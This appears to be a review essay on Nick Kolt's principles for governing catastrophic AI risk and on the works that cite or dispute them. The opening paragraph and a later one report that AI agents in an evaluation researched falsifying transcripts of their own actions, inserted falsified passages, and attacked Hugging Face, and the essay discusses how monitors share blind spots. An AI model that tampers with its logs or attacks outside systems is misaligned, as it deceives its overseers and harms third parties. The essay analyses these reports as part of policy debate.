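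Safeguards for AI often share weaknesses. A developer may use one model to watch another trained on similar data, so both could miss the same thing. Different checks may also depend on the same records, so one false transcript could mislead an automatic scorer, a company's safety team and an outside investigator. In the Hugging Face case, the agents researched ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Independence is easier to get from different kinds of protection, such as a monitor that reads transcripts and a network that physically cannot reach the internet. Kolt's word "uncorrelated" is better read as a goal than as a standard that a regulator could certify.

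Kolt applies the same idea to regulators. He quotes the economist Jón Daníelsson, who warns that a single financial regulator tends to prefer uniformity and share the goals of established firms. Kolt finds Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a *regulatory market* compelling. In such a market, the government sets a goal, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and private auditors compete for AI companies' business with their own methods of meeting it.

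The danger is that an AI company will hire the most lenient auditor. Wansley describes a similar race to the bottom among American states, in which the state with the weakest rules attracts the business. To address this, the proposal would have public authorities oversee the auditors. Those authorities would need enough expertise to tell a careful audit from a sloppy one, although one attraction of the market was that private firms would supply the expertise.

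The pressure can exist without a fee, as METR's work shows. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. In a footnote, METR says it worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR's staff have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. A regulator could remove some of this pressure by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from an industry levy, but that would also remove much of the competition that Kolt wants.

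### Scalability

Kolt's third principle is that AI governance should be "highly scalable", meaning it should keep working as AI systems multiply and take on harder tasks. He thinks mandatory human oversight, which both the EU AI Act and the White House's blueprint favoured, fails this test. As a made-up example, if a system made a million decisions a day and each took a person two minutes to review, the operator would need more than 4,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. The cost could also price out the people who gain most from cheap AI services, such as those who cannot afford a lawyer.

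This is a fair objection to reviewing every decision, but the Act does not require that. It requires that people *can* effectively oversee a high-risk system, which one supervisor might do by checking a sample of decisions and stopping the system when something looks wrong. The difficulty remains for very fast systems, because the damage may be done before anyone can stop them.

Kolt favors more funding for technologists who build automated auditing tools. He quotes Hadfield's prediction that regulating AI will take almost as much AI as the systems being regulated, or more. The Hugging Face investigation supports her prediction. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents".

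Somebody then has to check the auditing AI. METR's software had particular trouble distinguishing messages about tricking the scorer from messages about tampering with logs, so the investigators merged the two categories. People can also reread a random sample of the AI's findings, or hide known faults in the material and count how many it catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, they can estimate its reliability, but only for faults like the ones they thought to plant. A second auditing model from another developer might catch faults the first one misses. These checks work less well against a system that tries to deceive its auditor, and Kolt admits that some automated methods will fail or even backfire.

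### Experimentation

The fourth principle is that governments should keep exploring and evaluating new regulatory strategies, because nobody knows which methods will work. Kolt complains that lawmakers are locking in untested ideas. For example, the American and European proposals all heavily emphasize transparency, though it may prove technically impossible or of little use where the stakes are highest.

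His example is a bounty scheme that pays people who find vulnerabilities in high-risk AI systems. Officials first compare the quantity and quality of the reports with those they receive through existing channels. They then assign the bounty hunters at random to groups with different rewards, to learn which reward brings in the most important information. If the scheme does well, they secretly insert vulnerabilities into several systems and see whether anybody finds them.

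Random assignment makes this more than a pilot project. If officials let hunters choose their own reward, the best hunters might all choose the largest, and officials could not tell whether the money or the hunters' talent had produced the better reports. The final test needs more care than Kolt gives it. A criminal could find a vulnerability planted in a working hospital system before a bounty hunter does, so officials should use isolated copies.

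Wansley, whom Kolt cites in support of regulatory experiments, warns that randomised experiments may be infeasible or unethical for catastrophic risks in particular. He proposes that agencies run experiments on a new technology and temporarily ban or limit its use outside them, which protects the public and stops the industry from becoming entrenched. The agency would only have to show that a significant risk was plausible. But an experiment needs an exposed group and an unexposed group, and a large AI accident would not stay within the exposed group. A whole society also cannot give informed consent the way patients in a drug trial do.

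Officials also learn slowly from rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a new rule would halve that chance. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 90% without the rule and 95% with it, so after ten years without one, officials would have learned almost nothing about whether the rule worked.

Kolt's bounty trial avoids the ethical problem because it randomises rewards, which harm nobody. It could show that a larger reward uncovers more flaws, but officials would still have to infer that fixing those flaws makes a catastrophe less likely. Where they cannot randomise at all, they can review and update regulation periodically, which *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends as the default for new technologies. Reviews give weaker evidence about causes than randomised trials do, but they do not require a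 dangerous experiment.

### Greater weight on worst cases

All this costs money and may slow useful innovation. Kolt's fifth principle is that cost-benefit analyses of AI rules should give more weight to worst-case outcomes. He reaches this principle by comparing three ways of making decisions.

Ordinary *cost-benefit analysis* multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The *precautionary principle*, in the strict form that Kolt rejects, restricts a technology until somebody shows that it is safe. But doing without a technology can also be dangerous, for example if a ban delays a medical discovery. Wansley adds that the principle gives no clear answer when a technology creates some risks and reduces others. *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

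An example shows how much cost-benefit analysis and maximin can differ. Its figures are invented and represent the total benefit or loss to society.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rule | +100 | −1,000 |
| Rule | +60 | −200 |

Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe. Without the rule, the expected value is $100(1-p) - 1000p$. With it, the expected value is $60(1-p) - 200p$. The rule has the higher expected value only if $p$ is greater than 1/21, or about 4.8%. Maximin favours the rule at any probability, even one in a billion, because the worst outcome is a loss of 200 with the rule and 1,000 without it. It would favour the rule even if the rule eliminated the entire gain of 100 in normal times.

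This is why the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom Kolt relies, considers maximin a poor guide to most public policy. Sunstein makes an exception for some cases of Knightian uncertainty, because without probabilities nobody can calculate an expected value. Kolt thinks AI is often such a case.

His principle does not quite match this argument. Giving worst cases "greater weight" in a cost-benefit analysis normally means multiplying them by something, and the calculation still needs probabilities. If catastrophic losses count $w$ times, the rule in the example wins when

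$$w > \frac{1-p}{20p}.$$

To justify the rule, a regulator must multiply catastrophic losses by about five if their probability is 1%, or by about fifty if it is 0.1%. Kolt doesn't specify a multiplier, so two regulators could follow his principle and reach opposite decisions. At 1%, a regulator who doubled the losses would reject the rule, while one who multiplied them by ten would adopt it.

The weight also needs a justification, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counts the loss of 1,000 in full. On the most modest reading, Kolt wants analysts to stop leaving catastrophes out merely because they are hard to quantify. That would correct a real mistake, but it would not be enough to justify the rule at 1% in the example. On a stronger reading, a catastrophe deserves extra weight because it may be irreversible and leave nobody able to compensate the victims. This is a reasonable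 ground for some extra weight, but it does not determine whether a regulator should use a weight of two or fifty.

Officials can sometimes decide without settling on a weight or an exact probability. In the example, they only need to judge whether the chance of a catastrophe is greater than one in 21. If experts' estimates run from 10% to 30%, the rule is the better choice at every estimate. If they run from 0.1% to 30%, the better choice depends on which estimate is right, and maximin becomes more tempting.

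Even then, using maximin need not lead to regulation. If a strict rule blocked an AI system that could have stopped a deadly pandemic, the rule's worst case might be a loss of 1,500, and a regulator using maximin would reject it. Kolt accepts that restrictions can backfire, and notes that pandemic lockdowns reduced some people's access to healthcare. A regulator who follows his fifth principle therefore has to consider the catastrophes a rule might cause as well as those it might prevent.

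## How the article has been cited and what its critics dispute

Two works on managing AI risk, one on company audits and one on insurance, cite Kolt's article in passing as a reference for black swans. Neither discusses or disputes his five principles. Kolt himself has developed the ideas much further. The main objections come from writers who dispute a position he shares.

### Citations by other writers

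In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) argues that companies building the most advanced models need a team that checks whether their risk management works. The team would report directly to the board, so that senior managers could not filter its findings. Schuett cites Kolt, along with Taleb and Aven, when he warns that lists of AI risks will probably leave some out, including black swans. His use of "black swan" fits Taleb's definition better than Kolt's, because most of the dangers in Kolt's article are already on such lists.

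The proposal overlaps with Kolt's principle of anticipation. Kolt wants the law to protect employees who reveal dangers, and an internal audit team would give them a place to raise concerns. Auditors could also attend meetings to check whether a company is keeping its promise to pause development when its safeguards fall short. But the auditors would report to directors, who may have little financial reason to fix a product that endangers only outsiders.

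*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites Kolt just as briefly, for the principle that regulators and developers should focus on "surprise" and black swan events. Its mathematical model separates sudden catastrophes from gradual changes in risk, and its method deliberately excludes the gradual changes. Kolt could not exclude them, because slow damage to institutions is one of his three kinds of harm.

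Their proposal still helps with quantifying the risk of disasters that have never happened, a problem that Kolt's fifth principle leaves open. One group writes a detailed catastrophe scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its likelihood and cost. An agency publishes the results, and the process starts again with a new scenario. The precedent is an exercise in which the US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

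Suppose that a type of catastrophe happens $\lambda$ times a year on average and causes an average loss of $\xi$. An analyst who does not work through such stories has only a probability $\pi$ of noticing the danger. On average, that analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is wrong by

$$(\pi - 1)\lambda\xi.$$

If a hypothetical catastrophe happens once a century and costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing the catastrophe would miss, on average, $800 million of that annual loss.

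This formula treats the underwriters' estimates as correct. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the imagined losses but assume that they cancel out on average, which nobody can check because the catastrophes have not occurred. The Atlanta exercise is also only a partial precedent, because it covered losses but not probability. Insurers know what buildings and medical care cost, but the chance of an attack depends on the intentions of people they don't know.

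Keeping the two groups apart is still a good idea, because underwriters can more easily give a frightening story a tiny probability if they did not write it. The method could therefore calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. One risk, which the paper acknowledges, is that criminals might learn from the stories.

### Kolt's later papers

In his article, Kolt called for better information about AI but didn't say exactly who should tell what to whom. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) fills in these details. Governments would receive the most information, including descriptions of models that companies are still training. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about dangers and safeguards. For example, a company would tell only the government which biology data it had used in training.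 If tests showed that the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the company would tell all three groups.

The scheme covers near misses as well as harm. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can reveal a weakness before it kills anyone.

Companies have obvious reasons not to report, and the paper suggests several ways to persuade them to do so. Only developers that contribute reports would receive other developers' reports. Companies could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they reported in good faith. If governments wrote the scheme into law, they could punish false reports and shield companies from liability arising from their participation.

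The offer of access to other companies' reports will attract careful developers more than careless ones, because careless developers place less value on safety information. The legal shield also needs to be narrow. If it protected a company from liability for the harm as well as for the report, it would remove one of the few financial reasons to prevent harm to outsiders. Kolt and colleagues themselves warn that companies required to disclose test results may test less rigorously.

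*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) cites the reporting paper when calling for mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and monitoring of AI development. This citation makes more substantial use of Kolt's work than the two citations of the original article do. Gillian Hadfield is an author of both papers, so the support is not fully independent.

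Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, explain how a small fault could grow into a catastrophe. A complex system has many interacting parts, and the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from the parts. Damage can spread between connected parts, as when a power cut brings down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. AI could create similar loops if it controlled the water supply that cools the data centres it runs on.

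The paper's most useful addition is the argument that when harm spreads exponentially, the damage from waiting grows exponentially too, while the cost of acting early often rises at a steady rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 companies use an AI tool that may contain a flaw, and that the flaw would cost each of them $10,000. If the number of users doubles every week, waiting ten weeks for better evidence raises the possible damage from $1 million to about $1 billion. Suspending sales for those weeks, at a cost of $1 million a week, would be worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is real were above about 1%. If the tool instead gained 100 users a week, the suspension would prevent at most $10 million of damage and so would break even at best.

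In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt rejected the strict precautionary principle. Here he and his co-authors argue that precaution can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test when systems are closely connected and harm spreads fast. This gives regulators a reason, which the article did not provide, to weigh worst cases more heavily in some situations than in others. But the benefits of a useful tool may also multiply as it spreads, so that delay does more harm each week. And some catastrophes, such as a single attack with a chemical weapon, do not spread this way. Kolt and colleagues leave thresholds for particular settings to future research.

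They also criticise the EU AI Act for defining systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, which they say largely ignores unpredictable and cascading harm. The criticism is fair on foreseeability but weaker on cascades, because the Act's definition also mentions effects that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", a phrase the paper does not quote.

### Attention to present harms

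The oldest objection to Kolt's position is that concern about catastrophe draws effort away from helping people AI already harms. Legislators have limited time, and regulators have limited money. Someone refused a loan by a biased algorithm can show the harm today, while the victims of an imagined disaster may never exist. Talk of catastrophe may also suit AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and turns attention to rules for the future. In a 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", *Nature* criticized public warnings of human extinction, a more extreme outcome than most of those Kolt discusses.

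Kolt replies that the law should address both kinds of harm. Bengio and colleagues agree, and add that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. For instance, a company's auditors could look for both biased decisions and dangerous abilities. But the overlap is only partial, since testing whether a model can help make a pathogen doesn't show whether it discriminates against borrowers. Kolt doesn't explain how a regulator with a fixed budget should choose between the two kinds of testing. Bengio and colleagues propose more funding instead, asking major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research spending to safety and ethical use.

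Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how warnings of catastrophic AI risk affect public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

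This is good evidence that people can take on a new worry about AI without giving up an old one. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because committees have limited time for hearings, and time spent on one subject is not available for another. Reading a few headlines is also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage and lobbying.

Critics can cite the European Union's Digital Omnibus as an example of the priorities they feared. It delayed the AI Act's rules for uses such as hiring, where discrimination is a present concern, but not the main duties on general purpose models. However, the European Union attributed the delay partly to late technical standards.

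### Resilience and the speed of change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it has effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities. They want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

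A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for example, still has to test it, train its staff and change its procedures. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to notice faults. If most uses of AI spread like this, governments will often be able to respond to problems as they appear. Strengthening hospitals, courts and power companies would then be a better investment than trying to guess which disaster will come first.

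Kolt could accept much of this. He does not ask officials to forecast particular disasters, and his principles of diversification and experimentation are partly meant for cases where forecasts fail. In the complexity paper, he and his co-authors recommend resilience and adaptive management, methods that environmental regulators use to keep revising their rules as they learn. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo, but Kolt fits neither description.

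The two positions differ on harms that do not depend on society adopting the technology. A criminal can misuse a model on the day he obtains it, whereas faulty diagnostic software spreads only as fast as hospitals install it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, slow adoption offered no protection. Resilience might have, because strong security at Hugging Face would help against any intruder, human or artificial.

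### The case for leaving the law alone

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks that legislatures should mostly resist writing new rules for new technology. He sees a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He criticizes the general demand to "future proof" the law, and notes that members of a single US Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI.

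Dickinson and Kolt agree that nobody can reliably predict where a technology is going, but they draw opposite conclusions. Kolt sees this uncertainty as a reason to prepare, while Dickinson thinks it means that legislators will answer questions "before the questions have even stabilized". He also expects large companies to help write the rules and benefit from them, and agencies to struggle to update outdated rules. He would rely on existing general law, including contracts, criminal law and the right to sue for injuries, and let judges adapt it case by case.

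The AI Act gives him some support. Its first draft left out the general-purpose systems that became central to the debate within two years, whereas a judge applying ordinary negligence law could have heard a case about ChatGPT without a new definition.

But lawsuits work badly for the harms that worry Kolt, because victims often cannot trace the cause or find a defendant able to pay. Courts can sometimes forbid a threatened harm before it happens, but only if somebody discovers the threat and proves it. Several of Dickinson's historical examples, such as comic books and video games, also had fairly mild worst outcomes, so a legislature that waited too long to regulate them could correct the mistake later.

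Waiting may not produce the missing knowledge either. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let people count and compare the harms of drugs. Judges deciding separate lawsuits could not easily have built such a system. This argument supports laws for gathering information, such as the reporting scheme, better than laws that restrict what companies may build.

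Bengio and colleagues propose laws whose strictest parts would take effect only if AI reached certain abilities, which could narrow the disagreement. The requirements would relax if progress slowed, so companies would not bear the full cost of rules against a danger that never arrived. This answers part of Dickinson's objection. But legislators would still have to choose the abilities in advance, and the companies that know most about them would have the strongest interest in setting the threshold high.
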